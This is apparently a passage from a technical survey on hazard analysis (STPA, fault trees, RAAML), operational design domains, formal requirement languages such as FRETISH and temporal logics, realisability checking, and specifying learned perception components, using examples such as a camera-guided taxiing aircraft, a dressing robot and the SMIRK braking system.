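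Leveson and Thomas argue that software does not fail in the random way that fault trees assume. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies this argument to AI systems, where a control loop can produce an unsafe action even when every component operates properly. An analyst could add "wrong estimate" to a fault tree as a basic event, but its probability would vary by airport.

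Failure-based methods can be adapted to machine learning, though. Failure mode and effects analysis lists the ways each part can fail and what would follow. *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026) reports on a version designed for the risks of machine learning. Analysts can include a gap in the training images in such a list if they count it as a failure of the development process. The contrast with STPA then depends largely on how broadly they define "failure".

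### Storing the analysis

OMG publishes the Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML), an extension of SysML that lets engineers keep a hazard analysis inside the system model. *Integrating Safety and Reliability Analysis into MBSE* describes the original 2017 request for a way to store hazards and the harms they may cause, fault trees, failure mode tables and structured safety arguments. OMG's *RAAML* (2026) also covers STPA and links the analyses to elements of the system model. Version 1.1 became a formal specification in December 2025, and a beta of version 1.2 followed in September 2026.

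For the taxiing aircraft, a modeller could store the hazard, the unsafe left turn and the constraint on the estimate as separate linked elements. The modeller could also link the constraint to the `PoseEstimator` part, so that anyone replacing the estimator would find the constraint. The files that OMG lists for version 1.2 include libraries for STPA, fault trees and road-vehicle safety but none for machine learning, so a modeller would have to record missing shadow images as a general cause and explain it in text.

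*Mitigating Unsafe Control Actions in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Farokhi, Basnet and Valdez Banda, 2025) replaces the control structure with SysML diagrams, mainly sequence diagrams, which show messages between parts in time order. Messages pointing right count as control actions, and messages coming back count as feedback. This ordering makes it easier to notice a command that could come too late.

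### STPA on systems with learned parts

Few published studies apply STPA to learned components in enough detail to report counts. The table includes the ship navigation system that Farokhi and colleagues analyse, although they do not specify which of its parts, if any, are learned. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a car that drives on motorways using several networks trained together. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simulated delivery drone controlled by a single network trained by trial and error.

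| Study | System | Losses | Hazards | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farokhi and colleagues | Ship in Baltic winter ice | 6 | 2 | 7, for two control actions |
| Kou and colleagues | Car on a motorway | 4 | 6 | Selected examples only |
| Senczyszyn and colleagues | Delivery drone | 4 | 3 | 4, for one control action |

The hazard counts are a poor measure of how dangerous each system is, because they depend on how broadly the analysts worded each entry. Leveson and Thomas advise merging hazards when a list grows beyond about seven to ten. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), an STPA of a company's AI coding agent, lists eight hazards, including safeguards that do not match what the deployed system can do.

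Kou and colleagues extend the method to the development of the networks, from gathering information and preparing data to training, verification and deployment. One unsafe action they identify is designing an incomplete set of driving scenes, which biases the training data. They argue that analyzing only the car on the road would miss most such actions. The equivalent for TaxiNet would be collecting no images from clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow crosses the picture.

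The drone used a single network for everything, so Senczyszyn and colleagues had no separate commands to examine. They instead divided the flight into three tasks and treated "obstacle avoidance" as a control action. To look for the causes of unsafe behaviour, they then simulated flying the drone past a tree 20 times in each wind condition. It succeeded every time in still air, 95% of the time in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, and 55% of the time at 9 metres per second.

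They concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with winds up to 4.5 metres per second. The evidence for this is weak. A drone that fails one time in ten would still complete 20 runs without a failure about 12% of the time. The drone also came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, even in still air, which was the first hazard on their list. The success rate did not reflect this because it measured only whether the drone got past the tree.

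Opinions differ on how much work STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas write that it has proved much less costly than the traditional methods. Kou and colleagues rate STPA's cost as high and fault trees' cost as low, though these are ratings, not measured hours. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts.

### Has the analyst found everything?

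The usual objection to hazard analysis is that no method can show that the list of hazards is complete. The example above is incomplete because H-1 does not cover a fuel truck parked on the centre line, which endangers even an aircraft that follows the line perfectly. Leveson and Thomas list coming too close to objects on the ground as a separate hazard. TaxiNet's two outputs contain no information about trucks, so no constraint on those outputs could prevent the collision.

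The handbook describes the four categories of unsafe control action as "provably complete". This is plausible for the categories, since a command is either absent or present, and a command that is present can be wrong in content, timing or duration. But the proof doesn't cover the circumstances that make a command unsafe, or their causes. Senczyszyn and colleagues accept that their method cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario and that their tests may miss rare cases.

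Defenders of STPA reply that it finds more than the alternatives. According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus others. In some cases, analysts did not know that the system they were studying had been in an accident, and only STPA found the cause. Proponents presented some of these comparisons at workshops devoted to the method, so independent trials would be more convincing. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) offers a more formal structure for scenarios, meant to expose gaps and make the result depend less on the analyst.

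STPA's wording of hazards offers a better answer for the taxiing aircraft. "The aircraft leaves its taxiway" covers every cause, including those nobody has thought of. An independent position sensor that stopped the aircraft 6 metres from the line would do so whether the cause was a shadow, a software fault or a burst tyre. A short list of broad hazards can protect against gaps in the much longer list of causes, but it does not protect against a hazard it omits, such as the truck.

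### The operational design domain

The drone's wind limit is an example of an operating condition. The *operational design domain* is the full set of conditions in which the developers designed a system to work. The definition used for automated driving, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. If each condition $c_i$ is either true or false of a situation $s$, the domain is

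$$D = \{\, s : c_1(s) \text{ and } c_2(s) \text{ and} \dots \text{and } c_n(s) \,\}.$$

A situation is outside the domain as soon as one condition fails.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "operational design domain" for the learned component, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains. For example, an aircraft may taxi at night with a pilot steering, even though its learned position estimator works only in daylight. A component's domain can also describe its inputs directly. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the domain of a network that looks for welding defects limits image brightness, rotation (30 degrees either way) and how far the part may shift in the picture (5 millimetres).

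The domain differs from the *training distribution*, which is how often each kind of input occurs in the training data. People choose which conditions the domain includes, but the domain does not specify how often each one occurs. If the domain for TaxiNet includes dusk but the team took almost all its photographs at noon, dusk is inside the domain but rare in the training distribution. Training images that show snow do not add snow to the domain. The frequencies of the inputs an aircraft encounters can also change while it stays inside its domain, as when it moves to a sunnier airport with more shadows.

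The set of tested scenarios is finite, whereas the operating domain usually contains infinitely many situations. If the domain includes fifty airports, a thousand successful runs at one of them are evidence about only a small part of it.

### Writing the domain down

ISO 34503, an international standard for automated driving, groups conditions under scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that the standard requires no domain for a car that can drive itself anywhere, since its domain would be unlimited. An illustrative domain for the taxiing aircraft, with the same headings, might be:

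- Scenery: a paved taxiway with a continuous painted centre line.
- Environmental conditions: daylight, dry pavement and visibility of at least 1 kilometre.
- Dynamic elements: no other vehicle within 100 metres ahead.

OpenODD, a format from the automotive standards association ASAM, uses similar headings in a form that both people and computers can read. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes OpenODD's two modes, a restrictive mode that excludes anything unlisted and a permissive mode that includes it.

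The list above does not mention shadows. In restrictive mode, the aircraft could not taxi by camera on a sunny afternoon until someone added shadows to the list, ideally with evidence that the network can handle them. In permissive mode it could, and the developers would be responsible for its behaviour among shadows even if they had never considered them. The restrictive mode is safer in principle, but every real scene has some feature that no list mentions, so a very strict reading would never allow the aircraft to taxi by camera.

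### Counting coverage

To measure how much of the domain their tests cover, engineers divide each condition into classes, such as morning, midday and afternoon for time of day. The classification tree method, which is common in the car industry, arranges these classes as branches of a tree, and each test combines one class from each condition. Coverage is the number of combinations tested divided by the number possible.

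The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of operating conditions. Ten conditions with three classes each give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations. At 30 seconds per simulated run, trying each one once takes about 20 days, and an eleventh condition with three classes raises that to about 61 days. Fremont and colleagues made roughly 4,000 runs of the original TaxiNet. That many runs would cover less than 7% of the 59,049 combinations, even if each run fell in a different one.

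Engineers often settle for covering every pair of classes instead, such as "afternoon" with "worn paint". Ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with nine combinations of classes, which makes 405 combinations in all. Fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can cover them, because each test includes 45. However, these tests may miss a failure that occurs only when a clear sky, a low sun and a crossing runway are combined.

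Even full coverage depends on how engineers divide operating conditions into classes. One afternoon run counts as covering "afternoon", although the aircraft's shadow may not enter the image until an hour later. Finer classes help when engineers know which conditions matter. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), for instance, divides Boeing's TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and analyses the network's errors separately for each.

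### Inside the domain but unlike the training data

Suppose it is a clear, dry day, the centre line is freshly painted and no vehicle is near. Every condition on the aircraft's list holds. But a maintenance crew has left a pale hose alongside the line, and no training image contains a hose. The network outputs the distance to the hose instead of the line.

Under the definition above, with the permissive mode, the aircraft is inside its domain, so the error counts against the developers. The domain records where they intended the system to work and is not evidence that it will. They could also require the scene to resemble the training data, but a pilot cannot judge that by looking out of the window, so they would need a *novelty detector*, a program that raises an alarm when an input is unlike those in training.

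The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that such detectors are unreliable because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If TaxiNet's training never required it to distinguish paint from other pale strips, it may represent the hose internally in almost the same way as a painted line, so the detector would find nothing unusual. Programs that check whether the system is inside its domain have a related weakness, because they may also rely on learned components, for example to recognise rain in camera images.

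The National Academies conclude that developers cannot fully check these detectors before deployment, because nobody knows whether the test examples resemble the unexpected situations the system will meet in service. They recommend a continuing cycle in which the system detects new situations and developers collect data on them and retrain it.

In the meantime, the system can act cautiously when its estimates are doubtful, for example by slowing down or stopping. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet taxiway, but on a crossing runway it could leave the aircraft in the path of another that is landing. The analyst therefore has to check the stop command for the same four kinds of unsafe action as the steering.

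## Requirement languages, from structured English to temporal logic

Engineers usually write safety constraints in English first, and two careful readers can understand the same sentence differently. Consider a requirement for the taxiing aircraft, with invented figures:

> If the aircraft strays more than 2 metres from the centre line, it must be within 1 metre of the line within 3 seconds.

One reader takes this to mean that the aircraft must come within 1 metre at some moment during those 3 seconds. Another takes it to mean that the aircraft must come back and stay there for a while. An aircraft that weaves across the line for the whole trip could satisfy the first interpretation but not the second.

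Mavridou's *Formalizing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET* gives an example from an autopilot. If a sensor reading passes its limit while the autopilot is flying and nothing has failed, the software must make the aircraft pull up. This could mean pulling up once, when these conditions become true, or at every moment while they hold. NASA slides on similar autopilot requirements raise another question about when the response must come: "Instantly, or within a time limit?"

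A requirement language prevents such disagreements by limiting what an engineer may write and defining what each statement means. Some of these languages are close to everyday English, while others are mathematical notations that a computer can evaluate.

### Sentence templates

The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) is a set of five sentence templates. Rolls-Royce and many other organisations use it, according to *Just Formal Enough?* (Lúcio, Rahman and colleagues, 2017).

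| When the requirement applies | Keyword | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always | None | The aircraft shall stay within 8 metres of the centre line. |
| During a state | While | While the camera system is steering, the controller shall keep the speed below 5 metres per second. |
| After an event | When | When the pilot presses "stop", the controller shall apply the brakes. |
| After something unwanted | If … then | If the camera sends no image, then the controller shall apply the brakes. |
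| With optional equipment | Where | Where the aircraft has a second camera, the estimator shall compare the two images. |

The templates make the writer name the component and say when the requirement applies, but the text after "shall" is still ordinary English. For example, "When the aircraft strays more than 2 metres from the line, the aircraft shall be within 1 metre of it within 3 seconds" fits the third template and still has both readings.

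### FRETISH, field by field

FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, is a free NASA program for writing requirements in a stricter kind of English called FRETISH. It translates each sentence into a formula automatically. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, describe a version with seven fields. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. The taxiing requirement, with `distance` standing for the distance from the line on either side, becomes:

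```
in camera_steering mode whenever distance > 2
Aircraft shall within 3 seconds satisfy distance <= 1
```

| Field | In the example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | `in camera_steering mode` | The modes in which the requirement applies |
| Condition | `whenever distance > 2` | What triggers the requirement |
| Component | `Aircraft` | What has to comply |
| Shall | `shall` | That the sentence is a requirement |
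| Probability | Not used | How likely the timed response must be |
| Timing | `within 3 seconds` | When the response must hold |
| Response | `satisfy distance <= 1` | What must be true |

In the condition field, "upon", "when" and "if" refer to the moment a condition becomes true, whereas "whenever" refers to every moment it is true. Everyday English blurs this distinction. Suppose the condition is that an aircraft is more than 2 metres from the line, and the required response is to steer towards the line within 1 second. If the aircraft stays that far out for five seconds and its controller steers back only during the first second, the controller satisfies the "when" version of the requirement but violates the "whenever" version, which requires a response within 1 second of every moment the aircraft is too far out.

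FRET has ten timing options: immediately, next, always, never, eventually, until, before, and within, for or after a stated time. If the engineer leaves the field empty, FRET defaults to "eventually", so the response may come at any later time. This is risky for a safety requirement because no finite test can show that a system has broken the requirement, since the response might still come after the test ends.

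The probability field applies only to the timed response. Mavridou and colleagues considered putting it at the start of the sentence, where it would also cover the condition, but then a system could meet a requirement just because the condition rarely occurred. If another vehicle entered the runway on one trip in a thousand, a detector that missed every such vehicle would still satisfy the requirement with probability 0.999.

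The extended language allows 560 combinations of field options, each with a fixed translation. The team collected 391 probabilistic and related requirements from published papers, a public benchmark and an aerospace company, and could express 334 of them, or about 85%. The exceptions included requirements with time windows that start after the present, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units", and requirements with timings nested inside other timings.

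### From a sentence to a formula

A formula in temporal logic is true or false of a *trace*, which is a record of the system's state at successive times. *Linear temporal logic* adds four main operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →). At a given time:

- **X** *p* ("next") is true if *p* is true one step later.
- **G** *p* ("always") is true if *p* is true now and at every later time.
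- **F** *p* ("eventually") is true if *p* is true now or at some later time.
- *p* **U** *q* ("until") is true if *q* is true now or later, and *p* is true at every step before that.

This logic describes time in steps rather than seconds. With one measurement a second, an engineer could write "within 3 seconds" as "now, or one, two or three steps later", but at ten measurements a second the formula would need 31 alternatives. *Metric temporal logic* instead attaches a time window to the operator, so $\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\,p$ means that *p* is true now or at some time in the next 3 seconds.

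Writing *d* for the distance from the line, negative on the left, and assuming that the camera system is steering throughout, the first reading of the taxiing requirement is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(|d| > 2 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\,|d| \le 1\big).$$

In words, at every time, if the aircraft is more than 2 metres from the line, then at some time in the next 3 seconds it is at most 1 metre from it. Consider this trace:

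| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* (m) | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −0.9 |

The aircraft is more than 2 metres out only at seconds 2 and 3. The window from second 2 runs to second 5, when the distance is 0.8 metres, so the aircraft comes back in time. The window from second 3 also contains second 5. The formula requires nothing at other times, so it is true of this trace. With a limit of 2 seconds it would be false, because the window from second 2 would end at second 4, when the aircraft is still 1.8 metres out.

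For the second reading, suppose "stay" means for at least 2 seconds:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(|d| > 2 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,2]}\,|d| \le 1\big).$$

This formula is false for the same trace. The aircraft gets back within 1 metre at second 5, but by second 7 it is 1.5 metres out on the other side.

Small choices about time can be hard to notice in a finished requirement. *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) formalises a requirement for a drone whose motor draws too much current "for 10 seconds" in high wind. With one reading a second, the condition becomes true after 11 high readings in a row, because 11 readings span 10 seconds. FRET also produces a version of each formula that refers only to the past, which suits the run-time monitors that other tools generate from FRETISH.

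Requirements that include a probability need a logic that covers many possible futures. FRET uses the logic PCTL*, in which $\mathbf{P}_{\ge 0.9}[\varphi]$ is true in a state if the futures starting there satisfy $\varphi$ with probability at least 0.9.

### Measuring the margin

The formulas so far are only true or false. An aircraft that strays 2.6 metres and one that strays 7.9 metres both meet the 8-metre requirement, but the second comes much closer to breaking it. *Signal temporal logic* describes quantities that vary continuously over time and can give each formula a number, its *robustness value* ρ, which is positive if the trace meets the requirement and negative if it does not.

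For a simple comparison, the value is the signed distance from the limit: $\rho(|d| \le c) = c - |d|$ and $\rho(|d| > c) = |d| - c$. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, because a single violation makes it false, and "eventually" takes the largest value in its window. "If *p* then *q*" takes the larger of $-\rho(p)$ and $\rho(q)$, because it is true when *p* is false or *q* is true.

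At second 2 of the trace, the distance is 2.2 metres, so the condition has the value 0.2. The highest value of what must follow within the next 3 seconds is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, at second 5. The "if … then" part has the value max(−0.2, 0.2) = 0.2 at second 2 and a higher value at all the other seconds, so the whole formula has a robustness of 0.2 metres. The aircraft would still have met the requirement if every recorded distance were wrong by less than 0.2 metres. With the 2-second limit, the robustness is −0.2 metres.

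Test programs can use this number to search for failures by changing the starting position or the light in whichever direction lowers it. Calculating it for a requirement that joins the 8-metre and 35-degree limits with "and" would mean comparing metres with degrees, so engineers first have to put both on a common scale. A margin of 0.2 metres is weak evidence that the requirement was met if *d* comes from a network whose estimates are often wrong by half a metre. Requirements about the objects that a network detects in video need other logics.

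### Realisability and consistency

A set of precise requirements can still be impossible to meet. The previous section ended with an aircraft that stops on a crossing runway because its position estimate is doubtful. Suppose engineers give the controller these two requirements:

> Whenever the position estimate is doubtful, the controller shall immediately command a stop.

> Whenever the aircraft is on a crossing runway, the controller shall immediately command it to keep moving.

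These requirements are *consistent*, meaning that at least one possible course of events satisfies both, such as a trip on which the estimate is never doubtful on a crossing. They are not *realisable*, because no controller could meet both in all circumstances. If a shadow falls across the paint on a crossing runway, the controller has to command the aircraft both to stop and to keep moving.

Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021), in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, describe realisability checking as asking whether an implementation exists that always complies "regardless of the stimuli" from its environment. Gacek, Katis and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*, define it through *viable* states:

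$$\text{Viable}(s) = \forall i.\; A(s,i) \Rightarrow \exists s'.\; G(s,i,s') \wedge \text{Viable}(s').$$

Here *i* is an input from the surroundings, *A* holds for inputs that the assumptions allow, and *G* holds if moving from state *s* to *s′* on that input meets the requirements. A state is viable if, for every allowed input, the component has a permitted response that leads to another viable state. The requirements are realisable if at least one permitted starting state is viable. The definition of viability refers to itself because a component may have a permitted response now but none later. For example, a counter that must fall by one at each step and never go below zero has no permitted move once it reaches zero.

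Engineers could make the two taxiing requirements realisable by assuming that the estimate is never doubtful on a crossing, but the aircraft could still meet a shadow there. Removing crossings from the first requirement would be safer, provided that the aircraft has another way to find the line.

Gacek and colleagues learned the difference between consistent requirements and implementable ones in a university course. Six teams of four students wrote requirements for the parts of a microwave oven and used them to prove three safety requirements for the whole oven. All six proofs succeeded, but only one team had written requirements that anyone could implement. Another team required the remaining cooking time to fall while the oven was cooking, and to stay the same while the keypad was enabled and no button was pressed. An early version of the checking software had accepted these requirements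 because it checked only for consistency. The team's proof was worthless because it assumed a component that nobody could build.

Professional engineers make such mistakes too. In *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*, Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015) formalised requirements for an aircraft with four flight computers. One requirement was to set a failed actuator command to 0, and another was to set the command's gain, the factor that multiplies it, to 1 if a data link failed. The formulas for these requirements set the gain to 0 and 1 respectively, so no component could meet both if the two failures coincided. Automated analysis found this conflict, which the people who wrote and formalised the requirements had missed. The original English is less clearly contradictory, because the first requirement concerns the command and not its gain. A designer could have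 left the gain at 1 and set the final command to 0, so the conflict came partly from the translation into formulas.

### 146 requirements for a robot that dresses people

*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), a study of a robot that helps people dress, is the most detailed recent account of this work. Two researchers translated all 146 English requirements from an earlier hazard analysis into FRETISH, and an expert on the dressing robot and an expert on FRET checked each translation. The dressing expert spent about 10 hours over 10 weeks clarifying requirements, or roughly four minutes per original requirement.

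The team ended up with 117 different FRETISH requirements. Some English sentences contained several duties. The team split one of these, about a user who gets in the robot's way, into three requirements. Other sentences came from different hazards but required the same behaviour, so the team merged them and kept the links from each merged requirement to all its original hazards. For example, two entries became a single requirement to pause the arm and remind the user when the robot detects a potential collision.

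Of the 117 requirements, 44 use "immediately" and 38 use "before", together 70.1% of the total. The "immediately" requirements mostly cover reactions, such as stopping the arm when the robot loses track of the user. The "before" requirements cover order, such as checking a garment before confirming that it is the right one. "Immediately" means at the same step of the logic, as Chakraborty and colleagues point out, not that a physical arm stops instantly, so someone still has to decide how long a step lasts.

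One requirement is that correct dressing must happen before the task counts as complete. A robot that never completes the task satisfies this formula, so the specification needs a separate requirement that the robot finish the task.

The team then checked realisability separately for each of six categories of requirement. In four categories, the checker reported failures at the first time step, which the team attributes to missing statements about how the robot starts. Several checks timed out and one crashed. Two categories showed no problems, but one of them contained only one requirement.

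The checker also found a conflict between requirements for spoken commands. One required the robot to confirm ambiguous or risky commands immediately. Two others required it to use several means of communication before confirming a command when speech was incomplete or background noise was too loud. The robot cannot do both when a command is ambiguous and only partly heard.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose changing the first requirement so that the robot must use several means of communication before confirming. They repeated the check but do not report its result. The new wording removes the direct clash, but it also removes the duty to confirm, because a robot that never confirms the command satisfies the new requirement. Checking each category separately also cannot reveal conflicts between requirements in different categories, such as safety and communication.

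### How "high accuracy" became 0.9

One of the English requirements was that the robot should detect potential collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy". In FRETISH this became:

```
whenever potential_robot_user_collision Robot shall
with probability >= 0.9 immediately satisfy collision_detected
```

The figure came from the dressing expert's experience with laboratory experiments. Chakraborty and colleagues do not derive it from an acceptable rate of injury or from the number of potential collisions in a session. If a session had five, and the robot detected each independently with probability 0.9, it would miss at least one in 41% of sessions. That may be acceptable if the arm is slow and soft, but not if it can hurt someone.

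The requirement also covers less than the word "accuracy" suggests, because it doesn't limit false alarms. A robot that reports a collision all the time would pass, since it never misses one.

A further problem appears in the formula that FRET generated:

$$\mathbf{P}_{\ge 1}\big[\mathbf{G}(\text{potential collision} \Rightarrow \mathbf{P}_{\ge 0.9}[\text{collision detected}])\big].$$

The inner **P** concerns the futures that start from the present state, but "immediately" refers to the present state, in which the robot either has or has not detected the collision. The probability is therefore always 0 or 1, and replacing 0.9 with 0.1 or 0.99 would not change the meaning. The outer part then requires detection every time with probability 1. A robot that detected 95% of potential collisions would fail a requirement that was supposed to allow 90%. Mavridou and colleagues rejected one position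 for the probability field because it would have caused this problem, but combining the field with "immediately" causes it again. Timing such as "at the next timepoint" avoids the problem because the next state is not yet determined.

Writing "0.9" instead of "high accuracy" gave other people a definite figure to question, but the realisability check could not test that figure because it does not account for probabilities.

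### An aircraft engine and three other systems

In *FRETting about Requirements*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021) worked with an industrial partner to formalise requirements for an aircraft engine controller. They first translated 14 English requirements almost word for word. They then added 28 more detailed ones, using 20 test cases and hour-long monthly meetings over 10 months.

The first translation turned phrases such as "sensor faults" into single true-or-false variables, which showed how little the English had specified. After discussion, a fault turned out to mean either a missing value or one too far from normal, and "tracking pilot commands" to have a precise meaning that the written requirements had left out. The partner found FRET useful because "it forces you to think about the actual meaning" of the requirements.

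None of the first 14 requirements specified a timing, so FRET treated them all as "eventually". An engine controller could meet such a requirement by achieving its control objectives once, an hour after a sensor failed. The detailed versions use "until", but in some of them the condition is that the engine's thrust has its old value, and the response requires it to have the new value. FRET's definition of "until" requires the response to hold from the moment the condition becomes true, so the engine would need both thrusts at once. Farrell and colleagues meant the thrust to change, and they warn that using the same variable in the condition and the response could affect translation to other tools.

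The requirements also repeated the same definitions many times. A follow-up paper, *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?* (Luckcuck, Farrell and Sheridan, 2022), moved the repeated definitions into separate requirements. Because each requirement had a formula, software could check that the rewriting had not changed its meaning, which is not possible with plain English.

In 2025 the group reviewed this study with three others in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*. The table adds the dressing robot for comparison.

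| System | FRETISH requirements | Most common timings |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine controller | 42 | Until (28), eventually (14) |
| Lung ventilator | 121 | Next (50), always (34) |
| Inspection rover | 28 | Eventually (13), always (13) |
| Robot arm that grasps space debris | 20 | Eventually (17), always (3) |
| Dressing robot | 117 | Immediately (44), before (38) |

Across the first four systems, 66 of the 211 requirements use "eventually", either by choice or by default. The review also reports that FRETISH cannot express "for all sensors" or "for some sensor", so the engineers had to use workarounds on two projects. Some of the ventilator's requirements could not be written in FRETISH at all.

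### Can a precise formula be wrong?

The engine-thrust and collision-detection requirements show that a formula can be exact and still not say what its writers meant. Critics of formalisation can also argue that people may check a formula less carefully than the sentence it replaced, because it looks authoritative. The studies partly support this worry, but they also report errors that nobody had noticed in the English requirements.

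Some mistakes arise because the formal version replaces a vague aim with something easier to write. Backes and colleagues had a requirement based on pilots' ratings of how easily an aircraft handles. They replaced it with properties including a limit on the average signal sent to each actuator. They regard these properties as necessary for good handling, but an aircraft could have them and still be hard to fly.

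The aerospace company's requirements for automated taxiing, take-off and landing, from the study by Mavridou and colleagues, contain a similar case. One requires the system's estimate to be "accurate" in ideal conditions, and the formula makes the estimate exactly equal to the true value. This can work in a simplified analysis where the quantity has only a few possible values, but for TaxiNet's distance from the centre line, it would count a one-millimetre error as a failure.

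Translation can also expose a mistake in the English. Another of the company's requirements was to detect a runway intrusion with probability greater than "0.99%", which would allow a detector to miss 99 intrusions in 100. The FRETISH version has 0.9999, matching the 99.99% in a neighbouring requirement.

Experts in logic also make mistakes. When Mavridou and colleagues extended FRET, their rule for requirements that apply "in" a mode contained one wrong keyword. If the system entered the mode and never left it, the resulting formula required nothing. The wrong and right versions looked so alike that a reviewer could easily have missed the error. The team found it by comparing the formulas with separately calculated answers on thousands of small random examples. Such checks can show that a formula matches its FRETISH sentence, but not that the sentence expresses what the engineers want.

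The strongest evidence for formalisation is that it exposed errors people had already overlooked, such as those in the microwave and flight-control requirements. In the debris-grasping project, engineers built monitors from the formal requirements and ran them in simulation and on a physical robot, which revealed mistakes in the requirements themselves.

None of these studies had a comparison group that spent the same time reviewing the English requirements. Much of the detail missing from the engine controller's requirements came from meetings and test cases, and a good discussion without formulas might have found it too. Chakraborty and colleagues did not count how many points their expert clarified or how often this changed a requirement. The effort ranged from four minutes per requirement for the dressing robot to nearly an hour and a half for the aerospace company, whose 21 requirements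 took about 30 hours of discussion.

Engineers can reduce the risk by testing each formula on short examples with known answers before using it to test the system. FRET has a simulator for this. With the weaving aircraft example, an engineer who wanted the second reading would see that they had written the first. For the dressing robot, an imaginary detector that catches 95 of 100 potential collisions should pass a 90% requirement, but it would fail the generated formula.

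## What can be required of a learned component

Requirement languages express requirements in terms of quantities, such as the aircraft's distance from the centre line. A controller receives those quantities as inputs, so an engineer can write a rule for the correct output. TaxiNet's network receives an image instead, and Boeing trained it because nobody can write a rule that turns the pixels into a distance.

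### The specification problem

Pedestrian detection shows why a learned component is hard to specify formally. A small camera image, 752 by 480, has 360,960 pixels. The specification would need a formula over those pixels that is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian, in any posture, coat or light and at any distance. If engineers had such a formula, they could use it as the detector and would not need to train one.

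*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 19 people at five companies that develop learned perception for cars. One interviewee said the team would not break requirements down through the V-model, because it would be "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". Another could work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely people had to label the training images to achieve that accuracy.

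A sceptic can turn this difficulty into an argument against verifying such components at all:

1. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.
2. Without a definition, nobody can state a requirement for a pedestrian detector.
3. Without a requirement, nobody can verify the detector.

The first premise is true for practical purposes, but the second is false. A requirement can refer to the world instead of the image, for example that the detector must report any person standing on the road within 50 metres. To check this, a tester needs the right answer only for each test image, not a rule over pixels that works for every image. A tester who put the person on the road knows that answer. Similarly, a simulator records the aircraft's true position, which a tester can compare with TaxiNet's estimate.

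Human labellers supply the right answers for recorded street scenes, and they sometimes disagree. One of Habibullah's interviewees described labellers who had to mark which vehicles were in the car's own lane and became confused when the car was changing lanes. For a pedestrian detector, it is similarly unclear whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. The requirement therefore depends on labelling rules, which somebody has to write and check. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, a position paper, proposes extracting a widely accepted benchmark for concepts such as "pedestrian" and using it to find gaps in the data and the trained network.

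The third premise is correct, since verification compares a thing with its stated requirements. But the argument fails without the second premise, and it supports only the weaker conclusion that testers can check a sample of images but have no rule for extending the results to the others. In their survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins (2025) write that developers must be able to show that the requirements are sufficient and valid. The sceptic's doubts apply most strongly to sufficiency, because each kind of requirement below covers only part of what people mean by "detect pedestrians".

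### Error rates over stated conditions

The simplest requirement limits how often the network *f* gives a wrong answer under a stated condition *C*, such as daylight:

$$\Pr\big(f(x) \ne y \mid x \in C\big) \le p.$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* is the right answer, and the vertical bar means "given that". The requirement also has to distinguish between types of error. One of Habibullah's interviewees asked whether a detector would be good enough if it found every object but half of its detections were false.

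*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete example. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for cars that runs only in a driving simulator, on a straight rural road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian. A radar detects an object ahead and calculates the time to collision. If this is under 4 seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the object looks like those in the training data. The car brakes only if the object passes both checks and a few common-sense rules.

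The system must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this requirement according to two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. For the first, the system must identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under 4 seconds. For the second, it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The team then set numerical limits and had separate engineers test against them on 208,884 images that the developers had not used.

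| Written limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m: at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
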